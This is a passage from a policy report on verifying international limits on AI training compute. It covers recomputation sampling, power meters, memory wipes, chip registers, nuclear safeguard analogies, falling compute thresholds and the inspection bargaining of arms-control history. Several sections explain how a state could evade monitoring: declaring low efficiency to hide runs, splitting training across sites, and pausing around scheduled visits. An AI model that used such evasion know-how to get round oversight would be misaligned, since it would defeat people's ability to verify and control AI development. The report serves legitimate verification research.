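One reader of the draft replied that training is different because each step depends on the one before it, and a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software can stop a repeated run from matching the original. Forcing every training run to be exactly repeatable could slow honest developers and push them towards unmonitored chips. Cankaya advises beginning with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. Inference verification is therefore the most developed part of the design, but a limit on training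 compute most needs training verification. Verifying inference would still help, since confirming that most chips were serving customers leaves fewer unaccounted for.

Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the sealed room. They let a prover show mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data it used. They are still slow. One system took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter language model, which the chip could run in under a second. That speed is tolerable for checking a small sample of inference requests, but far too slow for proving a ten-minute interval on 20,000 chips.

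### How many intervals to check

The verifier doesn't need to recompute the whole run. If a fraction f of the intervals is false, a random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − f. After n independent checks, the chance of having found at least one false interval is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of intervals are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false interval is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If a smaller share is false, the verifier needs to check more intervals to have the same chance.

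| Intervals checked | Chance of catching a 1% violation | Chance of catching a 0.1% violation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost certain | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, if a fraction f of the items subject to checks is in violation, it takes about 3/f checks to detect a violation with 95 per cent confidence. A state that cheats steadily also has to escape detection in every audit. If 0.1 per cent of items are in violation, the chance of the cheating going undetected is 74 per cent over one month of 300 checks, but only 3 per cent over twelve such months.

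The amount of training the verifier must repeat depends on the length of each interval it checks. A 90-day run contains 12,960 ten-minute intervals, so 300 checks would repeat 2.3 per cent of the training. That would keep about 460 H100s busy for as long as the original run. If the verifier instead checked 300 single training steps of 20 seconds each, 15 chips would be enough, but the prover would have to save a checkpoint for every step or be able to recreate one on request. Cankaya imagines sealed rooms as small as three server racks, which would suit single-step checks much better than ten-minute ones.

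Cankaya observes that the number of checks does not grow with the amount of monitored computing. This is correct when a violation is measured as a fraction of that computing, but an agreement would set its limit in FLOP, and a run of a given size is a smaller fraction of a larger fleet's computing. OpenAI's fleet of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents could perform roughly 5 × 10^27 operations in 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. One per cent of that is 5 × 10^25, nearly as much as the whole declared run in the example. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP in that fleet, the verifier would need about 16,000 checks.

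The formula also holds only if each check of a false interval detects it. If checks work only half the time, the probability of detection falls from 95 to 78 per cent. If a forgery passes every time, 300 checks are no better than one. A verifier should therefore give the quality of the recomputation priority over the size of the sample.

Sampling also works only if the prover commits to the data before the verifier chooses which intervals to check, and cannot predict that choice. The records must cover all the work, because the verifier cannot sample intervals that are missing from them. Sampling is also unlikely to find false intervals unless they make up a meaningful share of the total. If something important were hidden in just one of 12,960 ten-minute intervals, 300 checks would have only a 2 per cent chance of finding it.

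If technical faults make one check in 1,000 fail, an audit of 300 checks has a 26 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm. With monthly audits, about three audits a year would raise false alarms at every monitored site. Some readers of Cankaya's draft feared that a state could hide real violations among these alarms once the verifier had grown used to ignoring them. Pilots need to measure the false-alarm rate before any government relies on the system.

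### Power meters and memory wipes

Recomputation can confirm declared training but cannot show that the chips had no time for anything else. To show that, the verifier needs an estimate of the chips' total work, which power meters can help provide because chips use much more electricity when they are busy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an accounting method in which the verifier compares the computing that the declared jobs required with the most that the chips could have done on the metered power. A large difference suggests undeclared work.

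If each chip and its share of the server drew about a kilowatt, the example run would use 43 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. Meters accurate to 2 per cent could miss about 0.9 gigawatt-hours, enough for roughly 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of hidden training. That would exceed the strictest limits in current proposals but would hardly matter under a limit of 10^27 FLOP. The amount that could go undetected grows with the size of the site, as it does at plutonium plants.

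The chips' efficiency creates more uncertainty than the meters do. Suppose the state declares that its chips ran at 40 per cent of peak speed when they could have reached 50. It could have finished the declared training in 72 days and spent the other 18 on a secret run of about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter the size of the declared one. Small changes in power use might reveal this, but only if the verifier knew what pattern to expect from the declared training alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists such modelling among the unsolved research problems.

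Power patterns can also suggest what kind of work a data centre is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software using power, network and chip-activity data recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. The operators in those tests were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who were. The paper also found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Until someone measures that rate and the software's accuracy against evasive operators, power readings are better for putting an upper bound on total compute than for identifying what it is used for.

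A memory wipe guards against a secret model or data that the prover has stored inside the perimeter. The verifier fills the chips' entire memory with random data that cannot be compressed, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it by a tight deadline. If the data fills the memory, there is no room for anything else. Wiping a cluster just before a declared run would mean that any model or data used later had to come in through a tap.

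The wipe has to cover almost all of the cluster's memory, because a small part of it could hold a large model. Training a model with 500 billion parameters takes roughly 8 terabytes of memory for the model and the figures used to update it, which a hundred H100s, or 0.5 per cent of the cluster, could hold. The verifier must also know how much memory the machines really have and be able to tell whether a reply came from the right machine. Reading a server's own memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya is not aware of anyone having shown that a verifier can tell the two apart over a network.

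Wipes also interrupt work. Cankaya estimates that clearing the fast memory in a group of several hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and clearing the slower storage drives would take hours. A half-hour wipe each week would take up only 0.3 per cent of the running time, so the operator could accept frequent wipes of the fast memory but would probably want to clear the drives less often.

### A data centre that both sides check

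The sealed room could be built in every monitored data centre or at a few shared sites. Harack and colleagues propose a shared, mutually verified data centre, which both sides would inspect and then monitor. It would receive records from network devices in the prover's ordinary data centres, repeat a sample of the declared work and report whether the results match.

The advantage is that the two governments need to agree on what is inside only one small building. They could examine a few hundred machines far more thoroughly than the hundreds of thousands in commercial use, and perhaps take some of them apart. The ordinary data centres would need only the network devices and enough physical inspection to confirm that no cable bypassed them.

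But the prover's models and training data would then have to travel to the shared building, at least in encrypted form, so Cankaya's draft keeps them inside the prover's own site. Every site then needs a sealed room, and each room is another place where secrets could leak to the verifier. Cankaya tolerates a small leak from the prover's ordinary servers, since a few thousand bits a second are too slow for serious hidden work, but even a few bits leaking from the sealed room could matter. Local rooms would be manageable if an agreement covered only a handful of very large training sites, but a shared data centre looks easier to guard if there are hundreds of smaller ones.

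### What each layer still needs

Three of the layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* are technical, and each could in principle verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | Evidence | Strength | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Signed records of what each chip ran | Could leave the smallest margin of error | Software that exposes disguised work, a way to check that a finished chip matches its design, and adoption by leading chip makers |
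| Network taps | Data passing between chips, for comparison with the declaration | Technicians could fit some versions to existing chips | Suitable taps, small trusted clusters, and proof that the traffic matches only the declared work |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of total work, alongside recomputed samples | Technicians could fit them to existing data centres | Accurate models of honest power use, tests for code built to fool recomputation, and tamper-proof server enclosures |

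The on-chip layer needs years of cooperation from Nvidia and its competitors, and the parties to an agreement might have to replace insecure chips already in use. Off-chip layers need less from chip makers but much more work at each site, where someone has to install the devices, build the trusted clusters and guard both. The main argument for using more than one layer is that they have different weaknesses. A flaw in a chip's firmware, for example, would not affect a power meter.

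According to the paper, a determined state could probably get round both the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress on these gaps. The paper's claims also cover only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, a threshold the example run easily meets. A limit low enough to cover a month's work on 1,000 chips would be harder to check by these methods.

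### Pilots and readiness

Two groups were running hardware pilots in the summer of 2026, according to Amodo, which operates one of them. Its pilot combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The recomputation uses DiFR, a method that tests whether an output is consistent with the declared model even when rounding differs slightly. The firm is also developing packet hashing, power analysis and memory wipes.

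Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs the other pilot on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid's testbed may therefore be more informative than a demonstration by a device's own builders. Amodo's account describes the work and its aims but gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs from either pilot.

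Published results so far cover separate parts of the problem. Researchers have estimated the location of H100s from signal delay, re-identified small numbers of chips by their manufacturing differences, and exactly reproduced a small model's output. DiFR and exact replay both apply to inference. The example training run would fill several hundred racks, and its internal traffic is the kind Cankaya considers hardest to tap.

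Some of the remaining work is ordinary engineering. Stock exchanges, telephone companies and government networks already use taps, and circuits that hash data at high speed exist in research. Engineers still need to find out whether glass splitters work reliably on the fastest links in AI clusters, how to power the taps securely, and how much traffic crosses the edge of a real AI data centre. The amount of traffic affects the system's cost, which Cankaya wants to keep below 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1 per cent. The current cost estimate assumes that total traffic is no more than 100 times the traffic from customers' requests.

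*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms for readiness. Site visits and coarse power monitoring are ready now. Software-based location checks need more engineering but no new research, while on-chip meters and cryptographic proofs of training still need research. The paper concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. It doesn't cover network taps, which may be the most promising way to make verification possible sooner.

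## Which nuclear methods carry over to computing

The IAEA's methods of weighing, sealing, sampling and counting work because of the physical properties of uranium and plutonium. AI chips share some of these properties. They are scarce, only a few very complex plants can make them, and each has a physical location. But a limit on AI training restricts how people use chips, and several nuclear methods cannot detect a use that doesn't move the chips.

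### Counting is easier

The nuclear material balance, which compares recorded stock with what inspectors find, also applies to chips. Accounts for loose plutonium almost never balance exactly, but chips can be counted individually and have serial numbers, so an honest operator's discrepancy should be exactly zero. If a register lists 20,000 chips and inspectors find 19,990, they can tell that ten are missing without a statistical test.

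MIRI's draft treaty, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adopts much of this system. Each state would submit a register of the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in its clusters, and update it at least every 90 days. It would announce planned transfers 14 days ahead so that inspectors could watch. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that an operator could not write off good chips as scrap. One computing centre reported a failure rate of about nine chips in 2,000. At that rate, an owner of a million chips would write off 4,500 a year, enough for several large clusters.

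Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. A database can easily track that many items. But those chips had the computing power of 2 million H100s, so losing track of one in a thousand would leave 2,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for in a single quarter.

### What a training run leaves behind

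Nuclear work leaves physical traces that inspectors can analyse years later, whereas a training run leaves heat, which disperses, and data in memory, which the operator can overwrite. Electricity bills survive, but serving customers for the same period could produce similar bills. Inspectors who arrive after the run has ended therefore depend mostly on the operator's records. To rely less on those records, they would have to watch the run or install devices that record it as it happens.

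The trained model remains after training ends. If the developer releases it, outsiders can test it. Surprisingly strong results might mean that the developer did more training than it declared, but they might also mean that it found a better algorithm. If the developer keeps the model for internal use, outsiders get no evidence from it.

Someone stealing plutonium has to carry it past seals, cameras and radiation monitors, but a chip can switch from serving customers to training a banned model without leaving its rack or breaking a seal on the server. Seals work much better on chips that are supposed to stay off. Under MIRI's draft, owners would have to switch off any AI hardware whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors or approved devices would continually confirm that it stayed off. Monitoring a sealed, unpowered server is much like monitoring a sealed can of plutonium, but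 the owner loses the use of very expensive equipment.

Inspectors can recover stolen plutonium and put it back under seal so that the state no longer has it, but they cannot do the same with a trained model. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive, so nobody could establish that the developer had deleted every copy. Late detection is therefore worse in computing. Inspectors would need to find a banned run before it finished, and preferably well before, because the checkpoints saved during training are also working models.

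### Krawec's 24 tools

Krawec examined the analogy one tool at a time. The paper lists 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate states and looks for a counterpart to each in two areas, model development and compute. Krawec then assessed feasibility in four ways:

- *Technical:* how complex the tool would be to build.
- *Institutional:* whether it would need several countries or one could develop it alone.
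- *Political:* who would be willing and able to run it.
- *Temporal:* whether it could be ready within a year or would take several years or decades.

Three worked examples received overall ratings of high, medium and low, with the high rating going to a version of the IAEA's open-source database adapted to cover AI. The agency's software searches the web for chosen keywords, tags each item by country, facility and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, and uses AI to rank its relevance. Analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries. The adapted version could collect model announcements, research papers, patents and shipping information on computing hardware. A research group could build it without the consent of any government or developer.

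Voluntary reporting got a medium rating. States can send the IAEA trade data that their agreements don't require, and can report monthly or quarterly instead of once a year. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, and could add summaries of their compute use. This could start soon, but it depends on companies remaining willing to publish.

The hardware inventory received the low rating, although it is the closest of the three to nuclear practice. An operator would confidentially list every chip, processor, circuit board, memory unit, storage drive, network device and cooling system in a data centre. Operators presumably already have most of this information, but no central body can compel them to report it.

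These ratings describe what people could do today, without a treaty. An agreement to limit training would create the missing legal authority, and the ranking might then reverse. Inspectors could check a compulsory inventory by counting, whereas a state would try to keep a secret training run out of open sources. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, not trial results, but they suggest that the main obstacle to an inventory is legal rather than technical.

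Krawec also recommends an international research initiative, possibly within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to write the formal standards that AI verification lacks.

### How often inspectors would have to look

Even counting operations needs a standard. Chips work faster when they store numbers in fewer bits, so a total depends on the format. MIRI's draft counts either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a developer could not lower the count by switching to a shorter format. It defines an H100 as performing 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If chips achieve 40 per cent of that:

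days to reach a limit = limit in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400)

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 1.7 million (OpenAI's total at the end of 2025) | 25 minutes | 41 hours |

The last row assumes that a developer could put its whole fleet to work on one run, which would be hard in practice.

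The nearest equivalent of a significant quantity is a number of chip-days, about 29,000 for a limit of 10^24 FLOP and 2.9 million for 10^26. Turning separated plutonium into a weapon part might take weeks whatever the size of the stock, but a training run of a given size takes less time at a site with more chips. The IAEA's one-month detection goal for plutonium would suit a site with 1,000 chips under the lower limit, or one with 100,000 under the higher.

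Suppose inspectors could recognise a banned run on sight. If a site needs 29 days to reach the limit, they would have to visit at least every 29 days to be sure of seeing the run, or every 22 days to give governments a week to react before it finished. At a site with 100,000 chips and a limit of 10^24 operations, they would have to check every seven hours, so they would in effect have to be stationed there.

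A worse weakness of regular visits is that a developer who knows the date can save a checkpoint, switch the chips to serving customers, and resume training after the inspectors leave. A stolen can of plutonium, by contrast, is still missing when inspectors next come. Surprise visits are better, because a 29-day run takes up 8 per cent of the year and twelve visits on random days have a 63 per cent chance of including a day of the run. A 95 per cent chance takes about 36 visits. That is feasible for a few small sites, but large ones need instruments that keep a record between visits.

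The limit also determines how accurate those instruments must be. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10^27 operations a year. A training run of 10^24 operations is 0.08 per cent of that, nearly the same share as 8 kg of Rokkasho's eight tonnes of plutonium a year. An error of 1 per cent in accounting for the chips' operations could hide 12 runs of that size. Under a limit of 10^26, the same error equals about an eighth of one run. Verifying a strict limit on AI training at the largest computing sites by accounting alone is about as hard as verifying the largest plutonium plants that way.

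### MIRI's thresholds

MIRI's limits are among the stricter proposals. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring states to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before they start, including the training code and an estimate of the total compute. If inspectors did not respond within 30 days, the developer could go ahead. Inspectors could also ask for checkpoints during the run or order a pause. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

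The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. This cut-off protects the main limit of 10^24 FLOP much better than it protects the draft's two lower thresholds. Sixteen chips would need five years to exceed the main limit, but only six months to reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of an existing model, and 18 days to reach the reporting threshold.

MIRI's later proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, explains that the 10^24 FLOP limit is so low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could do enormous harm. Some strong models already exceeded the limit in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The proposal would let people keep using existing models but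 bar developers from training new ones at that scale.

### Why a compute limit ages

Nuclear thresholds rarely need updating, because the amount of plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction is a physical property. A good designer can use less than the IAEA's threshold of 8 kg, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg. But no designer can reduce the amount severalfold every year, which is roughly how fast AI researchers reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability.

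Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale and separates gains due to extra compute from those due to better software. It estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. An earlier, widely cited study by Ho and colleagues found an annual fall of about threefold from 2012 to 2023 for pretraining alone, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

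MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range, 16× to 60× per year. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with less compute than any earlier model. A commenter on LessWrong objects that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily improve on their efficiency.

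| Yearly fall in compute for the same capability | Time until 10^24 FLOP achieves what once took 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 4.2 years |
| 6 times (Epoch AI) | 2.6 years |
| 16 times (MIRI, low) | 1.7 years |
| 60 times (MIRI, high) | 1.1 years |

The objection is a good reason not to plan around the figure of 60, but even the two lower rates are a serious problem for a fixed limit. At those rates, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP could match DeepSeek-R1 between nine and fifteen months after R1's release.

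Progress may also be speeding up. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports on an investigation at Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If compute efficiency alone improved twice as fast, Epoch AI's figure of 2.6 years would fall to 1.3.

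*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which a limit on compute could also slow the search for better algorithms, because spending on compute drives algorithmic progress. This is plausible, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. But a cap on the size of each training run would slow algorithmic progress much less than a cut in the total number of chips, because developers could still use the same chips for thousands of small experiments.

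### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of them advanced the frontier of what AI can do.

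Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute and that many recent gains had come from algorithms. A threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could therefore miss capable models. McCandlish added that this threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation, according to IT之家's Chinese report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

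*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and noted that Anthropic's figure includes training after pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are three times as efficient, so a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it.

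A hidden site could reach even that amount. Koopmanschap and Barten say verifiers could not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Sites of that size would need between one and ten months, and their operators would also need methods as good as Anthropic's. Still, a limit of 10^26 would now allow models that its drafters might have expected it to forbid.

### Training after pretraining, and in many places

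Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. This can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly equal losses, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149.

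An agreement that counted only pretraining would miss these gains. MIRI's draft counts any process that adjusts a model's parameters and treats all further training of models that existed before the treaty as post-training, subject to the lower limit of 10^23. That closes much of the gap. But developers can also get better answers by letting a finished model reason for longer or by running many copies, and neither adds to its training compute. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, almost all of OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to models that reason before answering.

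Developers can also spread training over several sites, which makes each one look less suspicious. A run that exceeds the limit is still illegal, because the total compute doesn't change. Under the MIRI draft, 63 groups of 16 chips could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month if the distance between them didn't reduce efficiency. The draft would count the groups as one cluster if they were networked to work together, but inspectors would first have to discover the connection.

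Slow connections currently make it difficult to train a model across small, scattered sites. Ordinary training combines the chips' results after every step. The draft treats separate machines as a single cluster if the link between them is faster than 25 gigabits a second. At that speed, sending a full update for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes about a minute. If each step took 20 seconds, the chips would spend three-quarters of their time waiting. If they exchanged results only once every 100 steps, they would wait about 3 per cent of the time, although the model might then learn less from each step. The draft would restrict research on methods like this because better ones would make small, scattered sites much more useful.

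Splitting a violation across several sites is a milder problem for nuclear inspectors than for those monitoring compute. A state can take 2 kg of plutonium from each of four plants, but it must eventually bring the metal together to make a bomb. The sites in a distributed training run exchange only data, so their chips never have to be moved to one place.

### Revising the limit

Defenders of compute limits reply that an agreement can lower the limit as algorithms improve, and both MIRI proposals provide for this. Anthropic treated 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply the rules only to companies that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. In a domestic law, this financial test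 exempts small firms, but it would be of little use against a secret government project, which might report neither figure.

Lowering the limit as efficiency improves keeps it meaningful but makes inspection harder. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, holding capability constant would mean cutting a limit of 10^24 to about 1.7 × 10^23 after one year and 2.8 × 10^22 after two. The number of H100s needed to reach the limit in a month would drop from 1,000 to about 170 and then to 28, as if the significant quantity of plutonium fell from 8 kg to 1.3 kg and then to 220 grams. After about two years and four months, 16 chips would be enough, and the cut-off for unmonitored clusters would also have to fall. If efficiency improves threefold a year, reaching that point would take just under four years.

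Revising the limit therefore gains time, and a treaty would have to settle in advance how to do it. Someone would need the authority to change the limit faster than governments can ratify an amendment. An automatic yearly cut would avoid repeated negotiations, but the parties would have to choose a rate from estimates that range from 3 to 60. AI developers have the best evidence, but they mostly keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. The treaty would also need a rule for models trained legally under an older, higher limit, since nobody can recall all the copies.

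MIRI would restrict research on better training algorithms so that compute limits become outdated more slowly. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. IAEA safeguards offer little guidance for this because they focus on nuclear material and facilities. A chip register would also reveal little algorithm research, which needs far fewer chips than a large training run.

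Limits could also use a measure other than FLOP. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Developers would agree not to go below a given loss until they could monitor their models better. Because better pretraining algorithms lower the loss, this limit would not become outdated as a FLOP limit does. But it would not account for capabilities gained through reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and would have hit a limit before o3, although o3 was more capable. Inspectors would also need to run the model on an agreed set of text, which requires far more access than counting chips.

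*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of a company's computing that goes to making AI more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. Companies would log every workload in chip-hours, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to confirm the cut in the example. But 6 per cent of a fleet the size of OpenAI's is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in a month.

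## What verification reveals, and whose instruments can be trusted

Inspectors would need close access to a rival's most valuable computing systems to tell a permitted training run from a banned one. A state could respect the limit and still keep them out, because they might learn more than whether it was complying. It might also distrust the devices they wanted to install.

### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

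Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often be better off agreeing to limits, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find that the usual explanation, each side's fear that the other would cheat in secret, is incomplete. It doesn't explain why so few states remove that fear by opening their territory until any cheating would be obvious.

Coe and Vaynman argue that giving inspectors access reveals more than whether a state is complying. Inspectors looking for banned missiles at a military base also learn how to attack the base. In their model of two states, one can secretly arm, at a cost and with some chance of success. The other watches for arming and can respond with an arms race or a war. Under a deal, the monitoring state makes concessions as long as it detects no arming. Greater openness makes detection more likely, but can also improve the monitoring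 state's position in a conflict.

A deal therefore has to be transparent enough that the risk of detection deters cheating. It also has to be secure enough that the monitoring state wouldn't gain more from exploiting what it learns than from keeping the deal.

Detecting cheating can conflict with protecting secrets, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a deal is worth 10 points to each state and no deal is worth nothing. Cheating brings 30 points if undetected and none if detected, so it is worth 30 × (1 − p) on average, where p is the chance of detection. The monitoring state gains 12p points from what inspectors learn at a site with few other secrets, and 20p at a site with many.

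| Access | Chance of detection (p) | Value of cheating | Value of exploiting access, few secrets | Value of exploiting access, many secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 40% | 18 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Regular visits | 75% | 7.5 | 9 | 15 |
| Free access | 95% | 1.5 | 11.4 | 19 |

A deal holds only if cheating and exploiting access are each worth 10 points or less. Records alone leave cheating too attractive, and free access exposes too much. Regular visits work at the site with few secrets, as would any level of access that gave a 67 to 83 per cent chance of detection. No level of access works at the other site, because the monitoring state would start to exploit its access once the chance of detection passed 50 per cent, while cheating stays too attractive until that chance reaches 67 per cent. Moving the secrets elsewhere or using a detection method that exposed less would help there,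 but adding inspectors would not.

The full model includes repeated bargaining but depends on the same comparison. Surprisingly, it implies that if monitoring gave away nothing useful, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

The model also implies that a refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating. In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that a state would keep inspectors out to protect its position in a conflict, even if everyone knew it was arming. In their main example, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the programmes, and it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons.

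Before the Second World War, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see the work. They made no deal on aircraft, because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked what the factories were making, but Britain feared they would discover how small its military stocks were. A large AI data centre is as easy to see as a shipyard, but, as with a 1930s aircraft factory, it is hard to tell from outside what work it is doing.

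Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then decided that it could not accept them on its own territory. The version agreed in 1987 allowed much narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also changed their minds, having concluded that their generals' objections to inspection had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting military power.

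Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their case studies account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the trade-off important, but they picked the cases for variety, and the figure doesn't measure how many agreements failed because of it.

### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks of 1963 nearly succeeded but failed over inspections. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government had earlier said that the West wanted inspections only to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. But in December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year.

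In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that the United States had already reduced its request from 12–20 inspections to 8–10. He accepted any reasonable precaution against spying while inspectors travelled to a site, provided they could confirm that they had reached the right place. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had hinted at two to four inspections, but Kennedy denied this. In his April *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy called it an "honest misunderstanding".

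The two leaders also discussed using instruments in place of some inspectors. Khrushchev offered three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil. Kennedy objected that all three would be outside the areas with the most earthquakes, and so least useful for telling earthquakes from explosions. He also wanted American or international observers to visit the unmanned stations with portable seismometers to check their readings and confirm that the instruments were working properly.

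By mid-April the West was asking for seven inspections and the Soviet Union was offering three. The two sides were also deadlocked over what to settle first, according to a joint letter from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963). The Soviet Union wanted to start with the number of inspections, and the West with how they would work. Macmillan had privately suggested aiming for about five, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his letter to Kennedy. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks records. The three governments instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without inspections.

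That outcome fits the model well, because the treaty covered the tests that states could detect from outside and left out those that required access. The gap between three and seven inspections fits less well, because Khrushchev had already accepted some inspectors and four more escorted visits would have exposed little. They would not have made detection certain either. If seismographs left 50 unexplained events a year and one was a secret test, three random inspections would find it 6 per cent of the time and seven would find it 14 per cent. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, but a treaty would not become safe at exactly three or seven inspections.

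In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, Daley (2026) interprets both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. This seems right, since Kennedy mentioned Congress's concern in his letter as one reason for insisting on inspections.

### Daley's three warnings

In an essay, Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers an agreement much like the reference case here, in which the United States and China must declare every training run above a set size. Daley gives three warnings.

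Evidence of compliance is mixed with secrets. Missile silos are easy to recognise and separate from civilian life, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI computing between the two. A data centre is visible, but the same cluster may serve customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

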